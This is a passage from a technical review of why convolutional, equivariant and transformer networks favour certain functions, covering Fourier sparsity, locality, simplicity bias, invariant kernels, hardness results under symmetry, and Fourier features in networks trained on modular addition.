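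Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected, convolutional with full-width filters, convolutional with small filters, and locally connected. Each kind had linear and ReLU versions, with one or three hidden layers. They computed the Fourier spectrum of each network's input-output weights and of the perturbations that fooled it. For ReLU networks, they used the gradient of the output with respect to the image in place of these weights.

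The sparsity measurements agree with the theory of filter width. For linear networks with one hidden layer, the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients was about 1,600 with full-width filters, 2,230 for the fully connected network and 2,620 with small filters. The Euclidean lengths were similar, so the larger sum indicates that the coefficients were less sparse with small filters than in the fully connected network.

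The networks with small filters also had the most energy at high frequencies, in both their weights and their perturbations. A further test on greyscale images used filters 3 to 32 pixels wide. The smaller the filters, the larger the share of energy at high frequencies, and adding layers increased the difference.

Locally connected networks showed much less of this effect, although their patches were just as small. In the clearest comparison, Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint signal to every image that revealed the image's class. The signal occupied a ring of low, medium or high frequencies. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without the signal, most of the linear networks reached about 41%.

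| Network | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Small patches, not shared | 100 | 47 | 55 |
| Full-width filters, shared | 100 | 40 | 41 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 46 | 41 |

Since the fully connected network can represent any linear function, its failure to use the signal at higher frequencies must come from training. The comparison also shows that a network uses the high-frequency signal well only when it combines small patches with weight sharing. The journal version of this work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), names both in its title.

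A related test scattered the signal over a random fifth of all frequencies. Linear networks reached 53% when fully connected, 70% with full-width filters and 97% with small filters. Ortega Caro and colleagues interpret the advantage of both convolutional networks as evidence of a bias towards sparse spectra. This is plausible for the full-width network, but a high-frequency bias would better explain the result with small filters, because that network had the least sparse spectrum of the three and most frequencies in an image are not low.

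Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, use almost no convolution. At about 80% accuracy, perturbations against them had lower frequencies than perturbations against ResNet18, a standard convolutional network that the team stopped training at a similar accuracy. Smaller patches led to higher frequencies. The first layer applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a convolution. When the team gave each patch its own weights, the frequencies fell further.

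None of these changes made the networks robust. The attacks succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images for every architecture, so the design affected only which perturbations worked. The effect also depended on the data, as the architectures did not differ on MNIST, which has little useful fine detail.

### Locality and the amount of data

Locality and sharing also affect how many examples a network needs. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) separated the two effects for kernel regression, which describes very wide networks trained with squared error. A random function, the teacher, generated the labels by summing contributions from small patches of the input. A second model, the student, learned from examples of the teacher's output.

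They found that the test error falls like n^(−α/s), where n is the number of examples, s is the student's filter width and α measures the smoothness of the teacher. The formula holds when the student's filters are at least as wide as the teacher's patches and the teacher is not too smooth for the student. For example, if α = 1 and the input has nine positions, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with filters of width 3 and 512 times as many with full-width filters. The formula does not depend on the length of the input, so small filters remain efficient on very long inputs. But if the filters are narrower than the teacher's patches, the student cannot represent the teacher, and more data does not bring the error to zero.

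The exponent is the same with and without weight sharing. A student without sharing needs more examples to reach a given error, by a factor equal to the number of patches, because it has to learn the same local function separately at each position. This factor stays constant as the error falls, whereas overly wide filters increase the number of examples needed by a factor that keeps growing.

The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched simulations with a few hundred examples or more. The error also fell faster with smaller filters on CIFAR-10. Favero and colleagues also proved a similar result for regression with an explicit penalty, with an exponent that depends on s and not on input length. The proof assumes that certain functions of the data behave as if they were Gaussian.

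### What weight sharing changes during training

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, October 2026) models how a network's features change during training, which kernel regression leaves out. The input has P positions, each with D input features, where D is large. The teacher applies one filter at every position, passes each result through a smooth nonlinearity and sums the outputs. The student is either a convolutional network of the same form or a locally connected network with the same patches. Each training step uses a new random example. In the limit of large D, a small set of differential equations describes the training exactly.

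When the positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected network follows the same path as the convolutional one but takes exactly P times as many steps. At each step, all P positions contribute to the shared filter's gradient, while only one position contributes to each separate filter's gradient. The result holds at any learning rate if the two networks start from corresponding weights. Random initial weights correspond closely enough when D is large.

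In this setting, weight sharing changes the speed of learning but not its course. However, the training data are unlimited, so the student cannot settle on a function that fits the examples but differs from the teacher. The result therefore doesn't show whether sharing would favour simpler functions when many functions fit a limited dataset, which is the situation in the theorems about frequencies.

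Filter width instead affects how many examples the student needs. The number is proportional to D if the student's filter is as wide as the teacher's, and grows like D log D if it is wider. A wider filter can hold the teacher's filter in several positions, all of which give the same output. Early in training, the student's weights favour each position and its mirror image equally, and the error stops falling. The random starting weights break this balance by an amount of order 1/√D. The imbalance then grows exponentially, so it takes time proportional to log D to become large. Mori and Weber found this by solving the equations numerically and have not proved it.

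The exact equivalence fails when positions are correlated. In one example with four positions, a correlation of 0.5 and noiseless labels, the locally connected network learned faster than the convolutional one, even without adjustment for its extra filters. Noisy labels put weight sharing at a lasting disadvantage. At a small fixed learning rate, the noise keeps the weights slightly wrong for as long as training continues. A shared filter has the same error at every position, and these errors add up when the inputs are correlated, whereas the independent errors of separate filters partly cancel. For four positions, a correlation of 0.5 and a teacher filter of unit scale, Mori and Weber's formulas give the convolutional network a final error about 2.3 times that of the locally connected one.

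This comparison uses the same learning rate for both networks. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant rate for each network and each length of training, the locally connected network was better in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs. The convolutional network's best rate was lower, and a lower rate reduces the effect of the noise. The model gives every pair of positions the same correlation, but in natural images the correlation decreases with distance, so the training length at which the convolutional network becomes better may differ for real images.

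### Large steps and small patches

The step size of gradient descent also creates a bias. On a parabola with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so gradient descent cannot settle where the loss curves more sharply than 2/η. In practice, the largest curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near it.

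Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, studied what this limit implies for two-layer ReLU networks whose neurons see only small patches. ("Sparse" here refers to the connections and not to frequencies.) They proved that the limit on curvature restricts a weighted sum over the neurons,

Σₖ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ gₖ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2·loss),

where wₖ and vₖ are the input and output weights of neuron k, and R is the greatest length of an input. The factor gₖ depends on which training patches activate the neuron. It is large for a neuron that responds strongly to many patches and close to zero for one that responds to few. Large steps therefore prevent widely active neurons from having large weights, but they hardly restrict a neuron that responds to a single patch.

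This matters because a network can memorise its training data with a separate neuron for each example. For a fully connected network, the "patch" is the entire input. When inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, a single neuron can easily separate one from all the others, and earlier work found that the step-size limit gives no useful guarantee in that case. Small patches of the same inputs are much harder to separate. If an input has 400 coordinates and length 1, a patch of ten coordinates typically has a length of only about 0.16. The patches cluster near the origin, and a neuron that affects much of the data has to respond to many of them.

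For such inputs, Liang and colleagues proved a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on new data and on the training data. With a fixed patch size and a large input dimension, the bound falls at a rate close to n^(−1/6), where n is the number of training examples. Halving the bound therefore takes about 64 times as many examples, and its constants depend on the dimension. With patches of ten coordinates, the measured gap fell faster than the bound, like n^(−0.34) for inputs with 100 coordinates and n^(−0.86) for inputs with 400. For a fully connected network with ten inputs, the measured gap hardly fell at all.

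Small patches do not guarantee this benefit. In Liang and colleagues' counterexample, no patch is longer than 1, and every training example with a nonzero label contains a patch of length 1 that occurs nowhere else in the data. Each of these examples can have its own neuron, with the unique patch as its weights and a threshold so high that no other patch activates it. This network fits any labels, including random ones, and the curvature of its loss is only slightly above 1 when there are many examples. A learning rate of 0.2 allows curvature up to 10, so gradient descent could stay at this solution. In an experiment with random patches of length 1, a trained network fit noisy labels while its curvature stayed near the limit.

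Patches of natural images look more favourable. A 3-by-3 patch of a colour image contains 27 numbers, but on CIFAR-10 three directions account for 90% of the variation between patches, compared with more than 100 for whole images. When Liang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with noisy artificial labels, the fully connected network fitted the noise and the patch-based one mostly did not. However, the labels came from a smaller network with the same patches, which favoured the patch-based network.

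The main theorems assume that all positions share their filters and that the network averages over positions. Liang and colleagues then dropped both assumptions and proved a bound with the same rate for networks with separate weights at every position, so the guarantee requires local connections but not weight sharing. Their proofs do not cover networks with shared filters and free output weights at each position, such as the linear networks in the theorems about frequencies, because contributions from different positions can then cancel.

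### What is left for equivariance

Sparsity in frequency depends on filter width. It weakens as the filters become narrower, even though the layers remain exactly equivariant. Lawrence and colleagues' extension to other groups has the same limitation, because their filters cover the whole group. Such a filter needs only eight weights for the eight symmetries of the square, which is practical, but it needs 6,272 for the group in their MNIST experiment. A 3-by-3 filter with eight orientations has 72. A practical G-CNN might therefore keep the bias across orientations and largely lose it across positions. This is an extrapolation, since the theorems about narrow filters cover only shifts.

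The learning-curve exponent and the guarantee for large step sizes are claims about locality, and both hold for networks that are not equivariant. The bias towards high frequencies depends on locality and weight sharing together. Weight sharing by itself reduces the number of examples or training steps needed by a factor equal to the number of positions, which is useful but does not make the learned function simpler.

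Marchetti and colleagues' theorem concerns symmetry itself, since it assumes invariance and no particular training method. But for shifts, the neurons it describes are incompatible with small filters. Their weights are Fourier components on the ring, which have the same magnitude at every position, while a neuron that sees only a small patch has zero weight everywhere else.

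## Do equivariant networks inherit the general preference for simple functions?

The remaining view is that all neural networks, including equivariant ones, tend to learn simple functions. A preference shared by all networks cannot explain why training leads linear convolutional networks with full-width filters, but not fully connected linear networks, to learn functions with few frequencies. But the theorems about linear networks have little bearing on networks with nonlinearities and small filters, where a general preference could explain much of the simplicity.

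### Random weights usually give simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the preference exists before training starts. Many weight settings compute the same function. If simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, almost any search for weights that fit the data will tend to find a simple function.

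They tested this on a network with seven input bits, one output bit and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. Seven bits can take 128 values, so each function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), which is about 1% for the most common one. If this formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can directly confirm at most ten of those orders.

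Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low when the list of outputs is repetitive enough to compress well. All the common functions had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its shortest logical formula and with two measures of how easily its output changes.

The theoretical argument comes from algorithmic information theory. If a computer runs a random string of bits as a program, the string starts with a particular 10-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰ and with a particular 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so outputs with short programs appear far more often. For other maps from random inputs to outputs, a similar argument limits the probability of an output of complexity K to 2^(−aK+b), where a and b depend on the map. The map must itself have a short description, which is true of the rule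 that turns a network's weights into a function. The bound does not prove that networks are biased towards simple functions, so the evidence for that bias comes from the experiments.

Sharing weights does not make this rule much longer to describe, so the argument should also apply to equivariant networks. To test this, Valle Pérez and colleagues gave random weights to a four-layer convolutional network and used it to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Labelings were more probable when fewer photographs were near a boundary between the two labels.

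The argument also depends on a condition about training: among the functions that fit the data, it must find each one about as often as random weights would produce it. In the seven-bit network, two variants of stochastic gradient descent approximately met this condition for one target function. Plain stochastic gradient descent never fitted the data, so the team could not test it.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) explains why the strength of the bias matters. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If the probability of each falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. With a slightly weaker bias, such as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity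 20.

Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias by changing the size of the random initial weights in tanh networks, where larger weights weaken it. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. With the largest weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the networks made many more errors on simple targets. Networks with small and large weights both did poorly on very complex targets. Larger initial weights also led to more errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Since the number of weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that the bias itself improves generalisation, although all the networks were fully connected.

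Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how a better architecture improves them, and address only the first question. Weight sharing is mostly relevant to the second. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments, a four-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with one hidden layer had similar error rates after training on 10,000 images sorted into two groups. The rates were 2.3% and 3.1% respectively on MNIST, 7.1% and 7.0% on images of clothing, and 32.0% and 34.1% on CIFAR-10. Most of the generalisation on these tasks therefore did not depend on convolution.

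### Invariance leaves fewer functions to choose from

Invariance excludes some functions altogether, unlike a preference. Suppose the seven bits form a ring and the function must ignore shifts. The all-zero and all-one strings do not change when shifted, and the other 126 strings form 18 sets of seven that are shifts of one another. An invariant function has one output for each of these 20 cases, which leaves 2²⁰, or about a million, of the 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. If the function must ignore every reordering of the bits, it can depend only on the number of 1s, which leaves 256 functions.

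All 256 of these functions have short descriptions compared with a typical list of 128 bits, but they can differ greatly in complexity. One of them is parity, which reports whether the number of ones is odd or even, so its output changes whenever any single bit changes. Symmetry can't explain why an invariant network would learn a constant function rather than parity, because both functions are invariant.

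### Spectral bias and invariant kernels

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Frequency in this sense measures how quickly the output changes as the whole input changes, whereas the frequencies of a linear predictor describe how its weights vary across positions. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) alternate at a high frequency across positions, but the linear function they compute varies no faster than any other linear function with weights of the same norm. Spectral bias therefore cannot explain why a linear convolutional network keeps one frequency and drops another.

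The theory is clearest for very wide networks, which can be described by a fixed kernel. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Any function on the sphere is a sum of spherical harmonics, which are waves grouped by degree. Degree 0 contains the constants, degree 1 the linear functions, and higher degrees vary faster. The kernel has one eigenvalue for each degree. When gradient descent minimises squared error on unlimited data, the error in a component with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt) over training time t, so a component with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn. For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d−2) as the degree k grows, so in four dimensions, doubling a high degree divides the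 eigenvalue by about 64.

A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Bietti and colleagues make it invariant by averaging the similarity between one input and every transformed copy of the other. They prove that the invariant kernel has the same eigenvalues as the original but keeps only the invariant harmonics. The preference for low degrees therefore carries over unchanged. The following table counts the invariant harmonics in four dimensions.

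| Degree | All harmonics | Invariant to the 4 shifts | Invariant to all 24 reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 121 | 30 | 8 |

At high degrees, the surviving share approaches one divided by the size of the group. For the four shifts, it is close to 1/4 from degree 1 on, but for the 24 reorderings, it is still about 1/15 at degree 10. A learner with fewer components to estimate needs fewer examples, and Bietti and colleagues prove that the number needed falls by a factor equal to the group's size once there are enough data. With little data, only low degrees matter, and the saving can be smaller.

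Difficult functions remain hard to learn even with this saving. If all we know about the target is a limit on how fast it changes, the error bound falls like n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension. In nine dimensions, halving the bound takes 32 times as many examples, with or without the symmetry. Mori and Weber describe their speedup from weight sharing as the training-time counterpart of this saving.

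So in this setting, an equivariant network inherits the general preference for simple functions, and its symmetry doesn't change how strong that preference is. But because the kernel is fixed, the result supports only a preference for low degree and isn't evidence for or against a preference for sparsity.

### Transformers and functions of bits

A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens and applies the same weights to each one. It combines tokens through attention, which gives each token more or less influence according to its content. Without information about position, reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way, so the network is equivariant to every permutation. Averaging the outputs then gives a result that is invariant to the order of the tokens. Most transformers receive information about position, which breaks this symmetry, but they still apply the same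 weights to every token.

Researchers often study transformers on functions of bits, which have their own Fourier expansion. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, every function of n bits is a sum of parities,

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ,

where S runs over all 2ⁿ sets of bits and the product is the parity of the bits in S. (These are the group Fourier coefficients for the group of bit flips.) For example, the majority of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

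The sensitivity of a function is the number of bits that would change its output if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. When the output is also +1 or −1, sensitivity equals Σ |S| f̂(S)², where |S| is the number of bits in S, so low sensitivity is the counterpart of low frequency. The majority of three bits has sensitivity 1.5, while their parity has sensitivity 3, the highest possible, even though parity has only one nonzero coefficient. A learner that prefers low sensitivity may therefore avoid functions with very sparse spectra.

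*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found a preference for simple functions in transformers, compared with LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and applies the same weights at every step. Both architectures share weights across positions, so weight sharing alone cannot explain the difference.

Peters and colleagues asked whether transformers can learn a function from corrupted inputs. They computed each label from the correct bits, flipped each input bit with some probability, trained the networks on the result and tested them on correct inputs. One task was to find the majority of five particular bits among 20 or 40, given 2,000 training examples. At modest noise levels, the median transformer of 300 did better than the best of 300 LSTMs and came close to the best possible accuracy. On the parity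 of four bits among 20, many networks of both kinds failed, but transformers succeeded more often once there was noise.

These tasks depend on which bits are 1, so a transformer without position information could not solve them. The experiments therefore test networks with shared weights, not networks with permutation symmetry.

### When the preference is too strong

Unlike most functions, parity and the majority of an odd number of bits remain the best predictors when the inputs are noisy. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 only when two bits are both 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. When both observed bits are 1, the probability that both were originally 1 is only 0.7², or 0.49. The best prediction is therefore always 0, and a network that minimises its error on the noisy data will learn a constant.

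Peters and colleagues prove that, for a random function of many bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is less sensitive on average than the function itself. By their formula, when each bit is flipped with probability 0.3, the predictor's average sensitivity is about 0.24 per input bit, compared with 0.5 for the original function. They also trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. Most networks reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data but did not learn the original function. This result alone does not show that a preference for simplicity caused the failure, because a different function already predicts the noisy data better than the original does.

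To separate the two causes, they built a target function that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much less sensitive alternative. Transformers moved towards the alternative, while LSTMs memorised the training data. When the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the target, but only for a narrow range of reward sizes. This is the clearest evidence that the preference itself can cause failure, although it comes from one specially designed function.

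In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on learning the parity of a hidden half of the input bits, sometimes with noisy labels. Transformers tolerated noise better, but fully connected networks could learn longer parities. Both learned the 16-bit task from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, and gave the right answer on the rest. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, fully connected networks reliably learned tasks of up to 22 bits, while transformers did worse than before.

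The next table shows why. It gives the transformers' percentage accuracy on the 18-bit task without noise. One set of runs always trained for 10,000 steps, and the other trained for 1.25 steps per example.

| Examples | Fixed steps, training | Fixed steps, test | Scaled steps, training | Scaled steps, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99 | 54 | 82 | 49 |
| 8,000 | 89 | 76 | 87 | 71 |
| 24,000 | 59 | 55 | 79 | 61 |
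| 80,000 | 51 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformers did not even fit the training data. Ten times as many steps solved the problem completely. The failure was therefore one of speed, and the function was within the network's reach. (At 8,000 examples both schedules have 10,000 steps, so the differences in that row show how much results vary between runs.)

Paren attributes the difference between the architectures to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison cannot establish this, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and used a different learning rate and regularisation. It does show that a function with a single Fourier coefficient can be hard for a network with shared weights to learn.

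### Symmetric functions that are hard to learn

*On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent cannot efficiently train equivariant networks to learn every symmetric function that a small network can compute. So even if equivariant networks tend to find simple functions, they cannot efficiently learn every function that is simple in this sense.

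Their results use the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the average of some quantity that depends on the input x and label y, and the answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. In the more restricted correlational version, the learner chooses a function g(x) and receives the average of g(x)·y. Gradient descent on squared error fits this version. For a network N(x), the derivative of ½(y − N(x))² with respect to a weight θ has the average

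average of N(x)·∂N/∂θ − average of y·∂N/∂θ.

The first term does not involve the labels, and the second is a correlational query, so one training step requires one query per weight. The tolerance represents the error from estimating the average on a finite sample. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 examples.

Parities show why such a learner can fail. Suppose the labels are the parity of an unknown subset S of 100 input bits, and the learner queries a function g whose values lie between −1 and 1. The correct answer is the Fourier coefficient ĝ(S). The squares of g's coefficients sum to at most 1, so no more than 1/τ² of them can exceed τ in size. For every other set, 0 is within τ of the correct answer and is therefore acceptable. With τ = 0.01, a query answered with 0 rules out at most 10,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, so finding the right one can take about 10²⁶ queries.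 At one query per weight in each step, a network with a billion weights would need about 10¹⁷ training steps.

Kiani and colleagues first apply this kind of reasoning to all invariant functions of n bits. The difficulty depends on how many sets of equivalent inputs there are:

- If the function ignores every reordering, the bound grows only like √n. The function depends on the number of ones, which for random bits is nearly always within a few multiples of √n of n/2.
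- If it ignores only cyclic shifts, the learner needs at least 2^(n−1)τ²/n queries. For 100 bits and τ = 0.01, this is about 6 × 10²³, a hundredth of the corresponding bound without symmetry.
- If the bits describe the links of a graph and the function ignores the numbering of the n nodes, the bound grows exponentially with n². The possible renumberings are far too few to offset the number of graphs.

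For shifts, symmetry again divides the resources needed by the size of the group, as it did for kernels, but the requirement is still exponential even after dividing by 100.

These classes are unsurprisingly hard to learn, because they contain every invariant function, including many with no short description. Results about functions that small networks can compute are more informative. One such result concerns graph neural networks, which update each node using its neighbours. Kiani and colleagues define a hard function by choosing a set of numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, and asking whether an odd number of nodes have 3, 5 or 8 links. A network with about n² weights can compute this, but a statistical query learner needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of n. The rule fits in one sentence, so a short description does not guarantee that training will find the function.

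They prove a similar bound for networks with one convolutional layer followed by pooling, when the inputs are Gaussian and the number of channels is proportional to the input length. A correlational learner needs exponentially many queries or at least one extremely precise answer. This result is for filters as wide as the input, so it does not show that networks with small filters are equally hard to learn. For some networks that first sort their inputs into a standard order, the bound is n^(Ω(log n)), which grows faster than any power of n but more slowly than an exponential.

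The bounds show that no method of this type can efficiently learn every function in the class, but a particular function, or the kind that occurs in practice, may still be easy to learn. The bounds also don't apply to methods that use individual examples in other ways. For real-valued functions, they cover only correlational queries. Kiani and colleagues describe a class of invariant polynomials with few terms that an algorithm can learn efficiently with general statistical queries but not with correlational queries alone.

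They also trained networks on examples from the hard classes. A graph network could not fit 225 random graphs with 15 nodes. A convolutional network fitted 500 inputs of length 50 but did not generalise. Both results agree with the theory, although 500 examples may have been too few for the convolutional task.

None of this contradicts a preference for simple functions, since it would help on some targets and hurt on others. Kiani and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing learning requires further assumptions about the functions or about biases in training, and they cite work by Gunasekar and by Lawrence for examples of such biases.

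### Few direct comparisons of complexity

Direct comparisons between equivariant and unconstrained networks are hard to find. Lawrence and colleagues made one, but they compared the networks by the norm that their theory predicts a G-CNN will reduce. A more neutral test, using the seven-bit experiment, would be to count how often random weights produce each of the million shift-invariant functions in an invariant network and in an unconstrained one. If the relative frequencies matched, the symmetry would have removed functions without changing the preference among those that remain.

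The closest measurement comes from a network that was encouraged but not forced to be invariant. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained transformers to tell two kinds of particle jet apart. One version was penalised during training if its output changed under a Lorentz boost, which describes the same particles from a moving observer's point of view. Accuracy was 94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without it. But with the penalty, the largest curvature of the loss was 8% as great, and the total curvature 12% as great. A smaller network also learned to imitate the penalised model faster and more accurately than the unpenalised one.

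Glowacki interprets both results as signs of a simpler function, but neither is conclusive. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum sharp, so curvature is an unreliable measure of the function. The penalty also shrinks if all the outputs shrink, and smaller outputs would by themselves reduce the imitating network's error. The curvature and imitation results come from one model of each type, the best of three.

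Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, used a ratio to address the problem of output size. They measured how much a network's output changes when the coarse content of an image changes, and divided this by the effect of changing its fine detail. A higher ratio counts as a stronger preference for simplicity. They applied the measure to CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, after further training on image classification. The ratio was 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101, both convolutional, and 3.18 for a vision transformer. The transformer's higher ratio agrees with Ortega Caro and colleagues' finding that small shared filters favour fine detail. But the two convolutional networks differ by a factor of 2.8, more than the factor of 2 between ResNet-50 and the transformer, so other features of the design matter at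 least as much as convolution.

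## Networks without built-in symmetry also learn Fourier components

Networks without equivariant layers also learn Fourier components, so such layers cannot be the only source of them. One test is the group composition task, in which a network receives the labels of two group elements, such as two symmetries of a square, and predicts the element that results from composing them. The best-known case is addition modulo a prime p, where the group is the p shifts of a ring. The task is highly symmetric, but the networks usually have no symmetry built into their weights. Each input number is encoded as a list of p entries with a 1 in one position and 0s elsewhere, so the network starts without information that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

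In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this kind of addition. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to get new sums right, a delay known as grokking. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the trained network computed cos(ω(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, using a small fixed set of frequencies ω. They replicated the result modulo 113, where there are 56 different frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda's transformers used only three to eight.

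### Adding with cosines

The network receives a and b separately, so it has to construct a cosine of a + b. Squaring makes this possible. If a neuron adds cos ωa to cos ωb and squares the result, it outputs

(cos ωa + cos ωb)² = 1 + ½cos 2ωa + ½cos 2ωb + cos ω(a + b) + cos ω(a − b).

Only the term in a + b is useful. The others, including an equally large term in a − b, cancel when four neurons work together:

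(cos ωa + cos ωb)² − (cos ωa − cos ωb)² − (sin ωa + sin ωb)² + (sin ωa − sin ωb)² = 4 cos ω(a + b).

A sine is a cosine with a different phase, so these are four versions of one neuron. In each version, the phase of the output weights is the sum of the two input phases. When the phases match this way, the terms in a + b reinforce one another and the other terms cancel.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with ω = 2π/7:

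- (cos 3ω + cos 5ω)² = (−0.901 − 0.223)² = 1.262
- (cos 3ω − cos 5ω)² = (−0.901 + 0.223)² = 0.460
- (sin 3ω + sin 5ω)² = (0.434 − 0.975)² = 0.293
- (sin 3ω − sin 5ω)² = (0.434 + 0.975)² = 1.985

The combination is 1.262 − 0.460 − 0.293 + 1.985 = 2.494, or 4 × 0.623, where 0.623 is the cosine of ω × 1. The answer is 1, but 6 has the same cosine. Four more neurons, each pairing a sine with a cosine, produce 4 sin ω(a + b), which distinguishes 1 from 6. Together the eight neurons give each candidate c a score of 4 cos ω(a + b − c). The table shows these scores divided by 4, for each of the three frequencies.

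| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Average | −0.17 | 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

One frequency is enough to get every sum right, but the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-highest answer. With all three frequencies, the gap is 1.17 and the wrong answers all score the same.

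### The largest margin needs one frequency per neuron

Networks of this kind can also add correctly without being sparse in frequency. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example and explains why training should avoid it. The network has one hidden layer and no shared weights. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, u, v and w, and adds (u_a + v_b)²·w_c to the score of answer c. The margin is the smallest value, over all pairs (a, b), of the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score.

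Larger weights give a larger margin, so a fair comparison has to fix their size. Morwani and colleagues use the norm (Σᵢ ℓᵢ³)^(1/3), where ℓᵢ is the Euclidean length of all the weights of neuron i. The exponent is 3 because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight.

They prove that, on the complete addition table, every maximum-margin network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons has the structure described above. Each neuron's three weight lists are cosines of the same frequency, with equal amplitudes and matched phases, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. The example for p = 7 is such a network, with eight neurons for each of three frequencies, or 4(7 − 1) = 24 in all. Its margin of 0.0171 at norm 1 equals the theorem's maximum. With frequency 1 alone, the margin at the same norm would be 0.0055.

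The proof has four steps:

1. The table treats all pairs alike, so assume that the worst case gives every pair equal weight.
2. Replace the highest wrong score with the average wrong score. The margin then becomes a sum of separate contributions, and each neuron contributes an amount proportional to Σ û[j]·v̂[j]·ŵ[−j], summed over the nonzero frequencies j.
3. Find the neurons that make this sum as large as possible for their length. If each list has its whole weight at one frequency, with a coefficient of size 1, the product is 1. If each list divides its squared weight equally between two frequencies, the total is 2 × (1/√2)³, or 0.71. One frequency is therefore best.
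4. Combine such neurons so that all pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers tie, as in the last row of the table. The average wrong score then equals the highest one, which justifies the first two steps.

The triple product in step 2 resembles the products of coefficients in linear convolutional networks, which come from weight sharing. The layers here are unconstrained, and the product comes from the symmetry of the data instead, because the labels make the sum of u_a·v_b·w_(a+b) over the whole table a convolution.

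Morwani and colleagues extend the theorem to groups whose irreps are all real. Each neuron then uses a single irrep, and every irrep except the trivial one (which sends every element to 1) appears. The network needs at least 2Σd³ neurons, where d runs over the dimensions of the nontrivial irreps. The group must also satisfy

Σ d^(3/2)·χ(g) < 0

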